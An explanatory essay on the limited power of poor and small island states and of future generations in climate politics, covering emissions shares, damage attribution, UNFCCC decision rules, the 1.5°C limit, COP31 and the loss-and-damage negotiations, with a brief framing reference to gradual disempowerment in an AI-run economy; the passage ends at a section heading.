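# Poor nations and future generations as climate victims without power, and what their record suggests for people in an AI-run economy

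## Who causes climate damage, who suffers it and who decides

Climate change is the warming of the Earth caused by the carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases that people release, mostly by burning coal, oil and gas. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for thousands of years, so where and when it is released has little to do with where and when it does harm. Poor countries in the tropics lose income because of gases that others released, and people not yet born will live with the warming from today's emissions. Neither group has had much control over the policies that determine how much warming there will be.

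For more than three decades, governments, campaigners and lawyers have tried to change this through talks under the 1992 UN climate treaty (the UNFCCC), court cases, and offices that speak for future generations. Their record may also be relevant to artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers argue that most people could come to hold little power in an AI-run economy, where AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. They call this gradual disempowerment, because it needs no sudden takeover. Few if any of them have compared it with the climate case, so the comparison is an inference, and it depends first on an accurate account of the climate case.

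### Shares of emissions

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate TRACE, an independent monitoring group, puts the total at 60.6 billion, according to Down To Earth's *GHG emissions reached all-time high in 2025*. Climate TRACE also reported each large emitter's change over the year in tonnes and in per cent, and dividing the first by the second gives the emitter's total. On this calculation, China released about 29% of the world's emissions, the United States 12%, India 7% and Russia 5%. The G20 group of large economies accounts for three-quarters, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Estimates of yearly changes are much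 less certain than these shares. UNEP's preliminary figure for the American increase in 2025 is 133 million tonnes, while Climate TRACE's is 16 million.

The least developed countries, a UN category of poor states with special standing in the climate talks, produce about 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions. This figure comes from UNEP's 2025 report, as cited in Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle' on expected warming* instead gives 3% as the group's share of the *increase* in emissions between 2023 and 2024, but a share of total emissions is the likelier reading. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) compares the main emissions datasets. In three of the four that cover all greenhouse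 gases, the group accounts for about 3% of emissions since 1990, excluding land use.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that cumulative emissions are a better measure of who caused the present warming than emissions in any single year. The ranges below show how much the datasets compared by Beynon and colleagues differ, and they include emissions from deforestation and other land use.

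| Share of all greenhouse gases | 1850–2024 | 1990–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | 3.5–5.5% | 3.0–5.9% |
| Small island states | 0.4–0.7% | 0.1–0.7% |
| United States | 18.2–19.5% | 14.0–15.6% |
| China | 12.6–15.1% | 18.8–22.4% |
| European Union | 11.9–13.3% | 8.9–10.2% |
| India | 4.9–5.2% | 5.7–7.7% |

Land use is the least certain part of these numbers, with an uncertainty of about ±70% for its carbon dioxide. It also matters a good deal for the poorest countries. If we count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, the least developed countries' share since 1850 drops to 0.5%.

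So the poorest and smallest states produced very little of the emissions, on any count. The 42 countries that the UNFCCC lists as developed account for only about half of emissions since 1850. When Beynon polled colleagues and contacts, virtually all of them put the share of 23 of those countries at 60% or more, but it is 36–39% in the datasets. Nine large developing economies, including China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, account for another 30%. The more than one hundred countries that are poor, small islands or both account for roughly 14–17%. For the question of power, the useful distinction is between these hundred or so countries and the big emitters, both developed and developing.

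Responsibility for emissions is also unequal within countries. Oxfam's estimates for 2023, which Beynon and colleagues cite, assign carbon dioxide emissions to the people who consume the goods. The richest 10% of people account for 48% of emissions, or 22 tonnes per person, and the richest 1% account for 17%, or 75 tonnes. The poorest half account for 8.4%, or 0.8 tonnes. Not all of the richest people live in rich countries. A government that presents its country at the UN as a climate victim may therefore also represent some heavy emitters, and poor people in rich countries have no delegation of their own.

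### Tracing one country's emissions to another's income

We can't tell who harmed whom, or by how much, just from knowing who emitted what. Callahan and Mankin (2022) worked this out country by country in *National attribution of historical climate damages*.

They used a simple climate model that calculates global average temperature from yearly emissions. They ran it with the world's actual emissions from 1850 to 2014, then again with one country's emissions removed from 1990 onwards, and took the difference as that country's contribution to warming. They did this for each of 174 countries.

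Some places warm faster than others, so the researchers next converted global warming into national temperatures. For each country, they fitted a straight line between its own warming and the world's, using runs from a dozen large climate models and twenty runs of one further model. A tropical country warms by about 0.6–0.7 degrees for every degree of global warming, and land near the poles warms by more than 1.5.

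The last step goes from temperature to income. From records for 1960–2014 they estimated how a country's growth in income per person, $g$, varies with its average temperature that year, $T$:

$$g = \beta_1 T + \beta_2 T^2 + \text{rainfall} + \text{country effects, year effects and trends}$$

The curve is a hump. Growth is highest at a temperature of $-\beta_1 / 2\beta_2$ and falls away on both sides, so that a little warming helps a cold country and hurts a hot one. Callahan and Mankin put the temperatures with and without country $a$'s emissions into this equation and let the differences in growth compound year after year. The damage they attribute to $a$ is what remains when one subtracts, from the damage of all warming, the damage that would have happened anyway without $a$:

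$$D_a = D_{\text{all}} - D_{\text{all except } a}$$

From 1990 to 2014, American and Chinese emissions each caused more than $1.8 trillion in lost income elsewhere, and also more than $1.8 trillion in gains. Russia, India and Brazil each caused losses of over $500 billion. Together, the five countries caused $6 trillion in losses, comparable to 11% of one year's world output. American emissions lowered income per person by around 1–2% across much of South America, Africa and southern Asia, and raised it by more than 3–4% in Canada, Russia and Scandinavia. The poorest fifth of countries had almost no effect on anyone's income but suffered the largest disadvantage.

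The two authors repeated the calculation across climate models, carbon-cycle settings and growth estimates, which gave some two million values for each pair of countries in each year. They counted a damage only where the distributions with and without the emitter differed at the 5% level. For the five countries that American emissions hurt most, the range of estimates excludes zero. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much each country warms, and less from the economics. The gains in cold countries are much more uncertain. The 5% cut-off also produces odd results for emitters close to it. Pakistan, which emits 35 million tonnes of carbon a year, is assigned 130 billion dollars of losses, while Bolivia, which emits 32 million, is assigned none.

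The results depend partly on choices that data cannot settle. Counting emissions from 1960 instead of 1990 raises the damage attributable to many European countries by more than 400%. Assigning emissions to the countries that consume goods, rather than those that produce them, lowers China's figure by 9% and raises America's by 1.5%. The method also measures only the effect of yearly average temperature on measured income, so it omits land lost to rising seas, which is the main worry for island states, and deaths that don't show up in output.

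Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published a better-known estimate of climate losses in *Nature* in April 2024 and retracted it on 3 December 2025, according to their employer, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Two published critiques had prompted revisions too large for the journal to treat as a correction. The amended results showed smaller economic damage, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025), and the three told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms of their data and method. They plan to resubmit, but the paper's figures are not usable until a new version passes review. Callahan and Mankin published two years earlier and used other data, so the retraction does not affect their result.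 It is still a reason for caution about all estimates of this kind, because statistical links between temperature and growth can change a lot when someone corrects the inputs.

Better proof of causation would not by itself lead to payment. When the country-to-country estimates came out, Basav Sen of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington, told Associated Press (2022) that they were very helpful but "only one piece in the popular pressure campaign" needed to secure payment. Whom campaigners need to pressure depends on how governments make decisions.

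### How the UNFCCC decides

The countries that signed the UNFCCC in 1992 sorted themselves into lists. The developed list now has 42 members, 23 of which have a formal duty to provide climate finance. All other countries, including Chad, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, count as developing and have no such duty. Within these groups, countries negotiate in blocs, such as the African Group, the Arab Group, the least developed countries and the small island states, and many belong to more than one.

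Members meet every year at the Conference of the Parties, or COP. They have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, meaning a text passes if no member formally objects. This helps small states. Health Policy Watch, reporting on a UNEP study of September 2026, noted that small islands rely on such universal forums to hold equal weight with the major powers. Their need for that weight is pressing, since the same study projects that a further 5–10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific.

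The consensus rule applies to the texts of climate agreements, though, and has little effect on emissions. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own national target and decides how hard to try. A committee reviews compliance but cannot impose fines or other penalties. According to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*, governments responsible for 63% of world emissions had submitted or announced new targets for 2035 by the end of September 2025, and most countries were off course even for their existing 2030 targets. A government can also leave the agreement, as the United States did. As a result, UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations, and the gap between the world's promises and its policies appeared to narrow, Mail & Guardian reported.

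COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, illustrated that an objection can block an agreement without securing a better one. Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that the hosts proposed a closing political text that did not mention fossil fuels. Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands refused it, along with the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and Panama, while Russia and 22 Arab countries under Saudi leadership opposed any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the conference presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU then raised objections over trade. In both accounts the text failed, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. Delegates did agree on 36 narrower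 items, and they reviewed the new loss and damage fund, from which 119 developing countries had requested about 2.8 billion dollars.

Vanuatu's refusal formally counted for as much as Saudi Arabia's, but a veto hurts only those who want the agreement. Without one, oil exporters carry on as before, which suits them, while the sea keeps rising around island states. Jasper Inventor, who led Greenpeace's delegation, was glad to have stopped a bad deal but still called the outcome "a failure for communities on the climate frontlines", according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). African negotiators left Antalya with a promise of unknown size. Governments had pledged a year earlier to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but they could not agree on the amount to be tripled.

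### Voice, leverage, own stake and proxy

It helps to keep apart several things that people often run together under the word "power".

*Voice* is a recognised chance to speak, vote or sue where a decision is made. Poor and small states formally have as much voice at the UNFCCC as any other state.

*Leverage* is the ability to make a decision-maker better or worse off, by giving or withholding labour, money, votes, goods or force. The same states have little of it. Nobody in Vanuatu votes in an American or Chinese election, and losing Vanuatu's trade would have no noticeable effect on any large emitter's economy. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the least developed countries, has some leverage because it mines most of the world's cobalt, and its export restrictions affect buyers. A coral atoll seems to have nothing comparable. The veto at a COP gives a state leverage over anyone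 who badly wants a text, but only voice with everyone else.

*Own stake* is the share of a harm that falls on those who decide whether to prevent it. It does not depend on how powerful the victims are. If heatwaves threaten both Delhi and Chicago, Americans who cut emissions to protect Chicago also protect some people in Delhi without intending to.

People who are not yet born have no voice and no leverage. They cannot vote, sue, strike or boycott, and they cannot promise anything in return for restraint now. At most they have a *proxy*, a person or body that speaks for those who cannot speak for themselves, such as a commissioner for future generations. A proxy can give them an indirect voice, but it gets no leverage from them, and they can't dismiss it if it does the job badly.

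### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows how these pieces fit together. Its numbers are invented and estimate nothing; the point is the arithmetic.

Suppose that unchecked warming does damage of 1 to the powerful, 3 to the poor and 6 to future people, 10 in all. The powerful decide. They give each group a *welfare weight*, which is how much that group's loss counts in the decision relative to their own: 1 for themselves, 0.1 for the poor and 0.05 for future people. A weight may reflect conscience, or fear of what a group could do, or an economist's discount rate (the yearly percentage that makes a future cost count for less than one today). Let $W$ be the weighted sum of damages and $x$ the fraction of the damage they prevent. If the first cuts are cheap and later ones dearer, so that prevention costs $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, they will choose $x$ to minimise

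$$W(1-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}cx^2,$$

which gives $x = W/c$. Prevention is then proportional to the weighted sum, up to the point where all the damage is gone. Here

$$W = (1 \times 1) + (0.1 \times 3) + (0.05 \times 6) = 1.6,$$

against 10 if everyone counted equally. The powerful choose 16% of the prevention that equal weights would give.

If both of the other weights are zero, so that the powerful care about nobody else, prevention falls from 16% to 10%. It falls no further because the damage hits the powerful too. Well over half of the protection that the poor and the unborn had in the first case therefore did not depend on anyone's concern for them. Doubling the poor's weight to 0.2, which might take decades of campaigning, raises prevention only from 16% to 19%. Halving $c$, for instance through cheaper solar panels, would double prevention from 16% to 32% without changing anyone's weight.

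The 10% floor is less secure than it looks, partly because it treats the powerful as one decision-maker. If they were instead ten equal countries that each acted alone and cared only about themselves, each would bear a tenth of the 1 that its emissions help to cause, so prevention would drop to 1%. When real governments choose their own targets and face no penalties, they are closer to this case than to a single decision-maker.

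The floor also holds only if warming hurts the powerful. If they instead gain 1 from it, and the weights on everyone else stay the same as in the original example, the weighted sum becomes −0.4 and they prevent nothing, even though the poor and the unborn still lose 9 between them. Callahan and Mankin found, with wide uncertainty, that the cool, rich, high-emitting countries were in roughly that position between 1990 and 2014, counting only effects on income.

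## Small island states and the 1.5°C limit

Small island states produce well under 1% of the world's emissions and have almost no leverage over the countries that produce the rest. In 2015 they still got a 1.5°C limit named in a treaty that nearly every government signed, although the large emitters had been content with 2°C. This is probably the best-known success of any group of climate victims at the UN. Eleven years later the world is about to pass 1.5°C, so their influence on the treaty's wording has to be judged separately from their influence on emissions.

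### From the 1994 draft to the Paris Agreement

The Alliance of Small Island States, or AOSIS, formed in 1990, two years before governments signed the UNFCCC. It now has 39 members, all of them islands or low-lying coastal states. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on the alliance's behalf, an international insurance pool for losses from rising seas. In September 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted the alliance's draft of a protocol to the treaty, which would have required developed countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2005. The draft contained no temperature limit. At Kyoto in 1997 governments adopted a protocol with binding targets, as the alliance had asked, but the targets averaged only about 5% below 1990 levels, to be met by 2008–2012. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol.

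During the 2000s the European Union and others came to treat 2°C as the most warming the world should tolerate. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) argued that 2°C was too much for coral reefs and atolls, and before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 it called for warming to stay well below 1.5°C. The slogan "1.5 to stay alive" dates from then, and Caribbean artists and campaigners revived it in 2015. At Copenhagen, Tuvalu asked for formal talks on a new binding protocol, and the chair suspended the session when China, India and Saudi Arabia objected. Leaders from about two dozen countries later wrote a political accord in private that used the 2°C figure and mentioned 1.5°C only in a clause about a review due by 2015.

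*Why we stay in the room*, by Fiji's chief negotiator (Michael, 2026), presents this as a story of refusal: small islands rejected the Copenhagen Accord, the conference could only take note of it, and six years later 1.5°C was in the Paris Agreement. The sequence is right, but the islands were not united. Tuvalu refused the accord, as did Bolivia and Venezuela for their own reasons, while President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives, who had been in the private meeting, urged delegates to accept it. The review promised in the accord was also useful. Dozens of experts gave evidence to it between 2013 and 2015, and its report called the idea of 2°C as a safe "guardrail" inadequate. Both the states that refused the accord and those that accepted it can claim some of the credit for Paris.

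In 2015, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together ministers who wanted a stronger climate agreement. Their group, the High Ambition Coalition, went public in the second week of the Paris conference. It included the EU, the United States and many African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Brazil joined near the end, but China and India stayed out. Having both rich and poor members made it harder to present the dispute as one between rich and poor countries. Article 2 of the resulting Paris Agreement sets the aim of holding warming "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

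The Paris Agreement commits governments only to "pursuing efforts" to limit warming to 1.5°C, so a government can try and fail without breaking the agreement. Because each government sets its own target, the large emitters could accept the 1.5°C limit without agreeing to any particular cut in emissions.

### Borrowed power

Political scientists have tried to explain the alliance's influence. Betzold (2010), in *'Borrowing' Power to Influence International Negotiations*, assumed that power largely determines how negotiations run and how they end, but argued that parties with little power can borrow it from outside sources. She applied this framework to the alliance's strategies and successes from 1990 to 1997, and concluded that the alliance had shaped the talks far more than its members' own power would have predicted.

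The alliance's sources of influence before the Paris Agreement included moral claims and outside expertise. A delegate whose country may disappear can make it embarrassing to argue in public for a higher limit. But embarrassment is most effective at changing wording, because other countries can end it by agreeing to the wording and giving up little else. Lawyers at a London foundation advised the alliance from its early years, and scientists gave it evidence on reefs and sea levels that other delegations could not easily dismiss as special pleading.

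Its partners mattered more, because some of them had leverage. The EU worked with the islands and the least developed countries at Durban in 2011 to obtain the mandate for what became the Paris Agreement, and in 2015 the United States joined de Brum's coalition. Such partners help only as long as they have their own reasons to, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice.

Betzold's conclusion is plausible, but one case without a comparison group can't show how much of the outcome was due to the alliance and how much to partners that wanted similar things. Before Kyoto, the EU was proposing a 15% cut in emissions by 2010, while the United States wanted only to return to 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The final average cut of 5% was much closer to the American position than to the alliance's 20%. The islands may have had a large effect on whether there would be binding targets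 but very little on how large those targets were.

The alliance found it harder to keep up its effort as the talks grew. Betzold, Castro and Weiler compared the activity and positions of the alliance and its members in 1995–2000, 2001–2005 and 2006–2011 in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*. They found that the group had become less active relative to other participants. Its members still broadly agreed on cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, but agreed less on forests. Overall, the researchers judged that the group had remained cohesive.

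Most of its members also negotiate within the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, which includes large oil exporters. *The Group of 77 in the International Climate Negotiations* describes how OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, has worked to slow the talks, which disadvantages the islands and the least developed countries in the same bloc. An island that negotiates through the larger group has more countries behind it, but it has to share a position with states that want the opposite outcome.

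Small delegations are a more practical problem. Klock and Castro (2022) used the participant lists of every COP and interim session from 1995 to 2019 to study how small and poor countries compensate. They can fill places with people from outside government, send more experienced negotiators, or keep their delegations coherent, but a delegate still can't attend two meetings at once. Michael writes that organisers at COP31 called consultations with ten minutes' warning, and that his team went almost two days without sleep because others might write key text in its absence. The conference had 124,611 registered participants in its official zone, according to Daily Sabah. During the talks, Fiji declared a nationwide state of disaster over a drought.

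### Where warming stands

The 1.5°C limit applies to temperatures averaged over decades, so a single year above 1.5°C does not breach it. The first such year was 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). In October 2026 UNEP concluded that the long-run average will also exceed 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian reported that, in UNEP's assessment, the world can no longer avoid an overshoot of more than 0.1°C.

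The best remaining outcome is a temporary breach, or overshoot. In the best case that UNEP considers feasible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, with a 66% chance of staying within that range, and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require a 45% cut in yearly emissions between 2025 and 2035. National pledges add up to a cut of 11–15% if governments carry them out in full. Countries would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century and store it permanently, an amount equal to eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. UNEP is unsure whether this is possible at such a scale.

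Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with more afterwards. If governments fully deliver their pledges and then continue similar efforts, the figure is 2.6°C, and if they also meet their announced net-zero targets, it is 2.1°C. Every five years of emissions at today's rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

UNEP also changed the path against which it measures pledges. The old path assumed deep cuts from 2020, and pledges would now fall 25 billion tonnes short of it in 2035. The new path starts from 2025 and allows a larger overshoot, which reduces the shortfall to 16 billion tonnes, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The change is reasonable because past emissions can't be cut, but it shrank the gap by 9 billion tonnes without any government doing more.

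For low-lying islands, exceeding 1.5°C and returning to it in 2100 is much worse than never exceeding it. UNEP warns that each additional year above the limit raises the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets and coral reefs. Ice that melts while temperatures are above the limit raises the sea, and later cooling would not lower it soon enough to help the people living beside it.

### What the limit changed

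The 1.5°C limit had its clearest effect on research. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's body of climate scientists, for a special report on 1.5°C. Until then, most studies had compared 2°C with higher levels. The report, published in 2018, projected that warm-water coral reefs would decline by 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. It also gave a timetable for meeting the limit. On paths with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

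Governments then adopted the 2050 date. In 2019 the United Kingdom raised its legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, on the recommendation of advisers who relied heavily on the IPCC's report. The EU wrote net zero by 2050 into law in 2021. Courts have also used the 1.5°C limit. In 2025 the World Court treated it as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal. All this would probably not have happened in the same form if Article 2 of the agreement had mentioned only 2°C.

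Whether emissions are lower as a result is much less certain. According to UNEP's 2025 report, the world was heading for 3–3.5°C of warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement and is heading for 2.8°C under current policies. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and growth in fossil fuels has been slower than forecasters expected ten years ago. But solar and wind power have also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, largely because they became cheap, and in the earlier model lower costs alone were enough to raise prevention. The effect of the stricter limit can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe the same decade under a 2°C treaty.

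The pattern across countries suggests that the 1.5°C limit added little where governments had no other reason to act. Over the past decade 63 countries reduced their emissions and 124 increased them, Down To Earth reports. In a thread on the UNEP report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets weaker than what existing trends would achieve. Such a government can cite the limit and meet its target without changing anything.

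The limit seems to have helped people who already had some leverage at home, such as British advisers and European campaigners, who could use it to ask for an earlier deadline for cutting emissions. Island governments could not use it to force China, the United States or Saudi Arabia to act.

### COP31 in Antalya

By November 2026 the islands were trying to defend what they had won. The Antalya Pact, the closing text that failed at COP31, expressed "deep concern" that warming would cross 1.5°C, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Prothom Alo, *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. The text left out the transition away from fossil fuels that every government had agreed to at COP28 in Dubai three years earlier. Instead, it included an aspiration to expand carbon capture, use and storage to a billion-tonne scale by 2035. Michael explains that island negotiators took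 "use" to mean pumping captured carbon into oil wells to get more oil out. The Turkish and Australian presidency also weakened and then deleted a reference to the World Court's opinion over successive drafts, as Devpolicy Blog's *COP31* (2026) recounts.

Nearly 40 countries objected, including the EU's members and several island states, according to Global Voices' *COP 31 was a flop* (2026). Accounts differ on how united the islands were. Michael writes that small island states rejected the text from the outset. In its closing statement, quoted in ABC Color's *Pequeños Estados insulares expresan decepción con la COP31* (2026), the alliance said only that *many* of its members had been unable to support it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group often critical of rich countries' negotiators, Chatterjee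 and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They also say that some island and least developed states lobbied beside the EU for a fossil fuel roadmap while others asked the presidency to leave it out. Their account of the closed meetings relies on unnamed sources, so it deserves some caution.

Michael says that more than 130 parties wanted the commitment to a transition included, while Chatterjee and Kung say that more than 100 developing countries did not support the roadmap. The UNFCCC has fewer than 200 members, so either someone overcounted or many governments backed the general commitment but not the roadmap, which is possible.

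Michael defends the refusal by arguing that each COP decision becomes the starting point for the next. If the islands had accepted a text that included carbon capture but not fossil fuels, he argues, they could not have won anything stronger at COP32 in Addis Ababa. Because they refused, the Dubai commitment remains the minimum. Recent history only partly supports him. According to Daily Sabah, the decision adopted at COP30 in Belém in 2025 did not mention fossil fuels either, yet Michael himself regards the Dubai commitment as still in force, so leaving fossil fuels out of a later decision evidently does not cancel an earlier promise. But the carbon capture target was new, and oil exporters could have cited it in later talks as the agreed alternative. The refusal probably prevented some harm to the text, though less than he claims.

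It also did little harm to other negotiations. In *Fiji rejects COP31 'failure' label*, Naimatau (2026) reports Michael as saying that delegates had adopted 46 of 67 core agenda items; the presidency counted 36 agreed items.

An earlier draft would have raised adaptation funding for developing countries to at least $120 billion a year by 2035, but the presidency dropped that figure from the final version (allAfrica, 2026; Prothom Alo). The figure was triple the $40 billion that countries had agreed on in Glasgow in 2021, according to allAfrica. Without it, the promise made at Belém to triple adaptation finance still has no baseline.

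Michael cites UNEP's estimate that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, compared with some $30 billion in public money from developed countries in 2024. He says the tripling goal would cover 20–29% of the need, or $61–88 billion. The deleted target would have covered 39%. Even if rich countries keep the promise to triple, the missing baseline could leave poor countries with roughly $30–60 billion a year less than they would have received under the deleted target.

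The EU, the islands' strongest partner on fossil fuels, opposed them on new climate finance. According to Global Voices, its climate commissioner had reportedly called any discussion of such finance "dead in the water" before the talks began. In the closing hours, the EU joined the Marshall Islands in defending a sentence about fossil fuels, but the Marshall Islands' envoy, Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, still complained that partners had come "with empty hands".

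Her delegation's veto could not restore the $120 billion or close a coal plant in another country. The money would have to come from the budgets of governments that answer to their own voters. The alliance has asked for the useful parts of the draft, including the tripling of adaptation finance, to produce results before the end of 2027, which again requires the consent of the governments that would pay.

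## The demand for compensation, from 1991 to the 2023 agreement on a fund

Small islands won the 1.5°C limit partly because governments could accept it without promising any particular cut in emissions. Compensation is a harder test of the islands' influence because somebody has to pay it. The islands first asked for it in 1991, before the UNFCCC existed, and governments agreed to a fund in 2022. By then, negotiators had removed nearly every provision that would have obliged anyone to pay.

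In these talks, *loss and damage* means climate harm that people did not, or could not, avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. The training programme ecbi, in its *Pocket Guide on Loss and Damage under the UNFCCC* (2023), separates harm that more effort would have prevented from harm that is unavoidable. An example of the first is a village that floods because its government couldn't afford a sea wall, and an example of the second is a coral reef that has died and can't be brought back.

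### Vanuatu's insurance pool

The original demand came in AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991), which Vanuatu put forward while governments were still drafting the treaty. It proposed an international pool, funded by compulsory contributions from industrialised countries, to compensate the most vulnerable small islands and low-lying coastal developing countries for losses from rising seas.

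Governments would first have agreed on a total, as a percentage of the payers' combined gross national product (GNP). They would then have divided it by a formula adapted from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents. Country $i$'s share of the bill was to be

$$s_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\text{GNP}_i}{\text{GNP of all payers}} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\text{CO}_{2,i}}{\text{CO}_2\text{ of all payers}}$$

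A country with a fifth of the group's output and emissions would have paid a fifth of the total. If it alone had halved its emissions, its share of the payment would have dropped to about 15.6%.

Nobody would have paid anything until ten years after the treaty took effect, which turned out to be 2004. Payments would have started then only if the sea was rising at least as fast as a rate that governments had yet to agree on. If it wasn't, they would have checked again every five years. An island could have claimed only after both the global and the local sea level had passed agreed marks. The alliance calculated that money invested at 5% above inflation would grow to 4.3 times its value in thirty years and 7 times in forty, so modest early payments could have met large later claims.

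The pool would have covered land abandoned to the sea and emergency measures against an immediate threat. A separate climate fund would have paid for sea walls built well in advance. The alliance did not insist on covering hurricanes, because nobody could yet prove that warming had caused them. It did want the pool to count losses that have no market price, including a people's homeland, and it pointed out that a drowned island could also lose the rights to the 200 miles of ocean around it. Assessors could reduce a payment if the country might reasonably have prevented the damage, but they had to consider whether it could have afforded to.

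Wilford, in *Insuring against sea level rise*, explained why ordinary insurance and lawsuits would not work. Insurers cover events that may or may not happen, but some sea-level rise was already inevitable. A lawsuit must identify who caused the damage, and he thought it highly unlikely that anyone could ever trace climate damage conclusively to a legally definable source. The international fund for oil spills was a partial precedent. It collects a levy from oil importers and pays victims when the shipowner can't pay or isn't required to. The islands' pool likewise required no proof that a particular country had caused the flooding of a particular village.

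The alliance also argued that the scheme would give rich countries a reason to cut emissions. The effect could be large. In the invented example from the first section, the powerful chose 16% of the prevention that equal weights would give. If they had to reimburse the poor's losses in full, their stake would rise from 1 to 4, the weighted sum from 1.6 to 4.3, and prevention from 16% to 43%. A donation that doesn't vary with the damage would leave prevention at 16%. The 1991 formula fell between these two cases, since contributions depended partly on emissions and partly on expected claims.

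That link to claims also gave the payers reason to worry. The alliance's explanatory notes described a single contribution, but under one clause the yearly conference would set new contributions for each insurance period, large enough to meet the claims it expected. A finance minister could reasonably have read this as an unlimited liability, although under other clauses claims would be scaled down if the money ran out.

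By December 1991 the pool was Annex V of the draft treaty, published in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated working document* (1991). The annex was in square brackets because governments had not agreed on it. It stayed in the draft until the last negotiating meeting, in New York in May 1992. According to the United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, negotiators then dropped every substantive annex, because too little time remained to settle details and because some countries thought the treaty should not contain detailed mechanisms. The final treaty mentioned insurance in Article 4.8, among the actions to which governments must give "full consideration", but left out the compulsory contributions, the formula and the right to claim.

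### From Bali to Warsaw

The phrase "loss and damage" came back at Bali in 2007, in a plan for the next round of talks. Governments agreed to consider "means to address" it in vulnerable developing countries, but listed this under adaptation, next to disaster reduction. *Loss and Damage from Climate Change* recounts that developed states had agreed to do more on adaptation in return for developing states doing more on emissions.

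In 2008 the alliance proposed a broader scheme. Burkett (2016), in *Reading Between the Red Lines*, describes its three parts: insurance against severe weather, help with assessing and managing risk, and compensation and rehabilitation for unavoidable damage such as land lost to the sea. The alliance first regarded the scheme as a kind of adaptation aid, but changed its mind as it became clear that adaptation could not cover such losses, either in theory or in practice. Governments began a work programme at Cancún in 2010, and at Doha in 2012 they promised to set up an institution at the next conference, in Warsaw.

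Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines just before the Warsaw talks opened in November 2013, and the country's chief delegate, Yeb Sano, vowed to go on hunger strike until the talks made progress. The Group of 77 and China asked for loss and damage to become a third pillar of the UNFCCC, separate from cutting emissions and adaptation. Down To Earth reported that developed countries wanted to leave the subject until after 2015. At about four in the morning on 20 November, the Bolivian delegate Juan Hoffmaister, acting for the whole group, walked out.

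IPS's *G77 Walk-out at COP19 as Rich Countries Use Delaying Tactics* (2013) blames Norway for trying to move loss and damage out of the climate treaty, and Australia for rudeness. Its account of the closed session comes from Bolivia's delegation and a campaigner, so it may be one-sided. The American position is better documented because someone leaked the briefing. According to The Hindu, the United States would, at worst, accept loss and damage as another stream under adaptation.

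The main dispute in the final session was whether to place the new mechanism "under" the existing adaptation framework, as the draft proposed. The United States insisted on the word, and the developing countries rejected it. Zhu reports in *COP 19 establishes Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage* that about an hour of huddled talks produced a compromise. The final text kept "under", but the developing countries gained two things compared with the president's draft, UNFCCC's *Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage associated with climate change impacts* (2013). Governments acknowledged that loss and damage "in some cases involves more than" adaptation can reduce, and they agreed to review the mechanism's structure and mandate in 2016.

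The Warsaw International Mechanism was close to the American fallback. It had an executive committee, whose first members came from existing UN climate committees, and its job was to gather knowledge, coordinate other bodies and help to mobilise support. It had no money to distribute and no power to award compensation. The walkout showed how strongly developing countries felt and may have prevented a further delay, but governments had already agreed at Doha to set up some kind of institution.

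### Article 8 and paragraph 51

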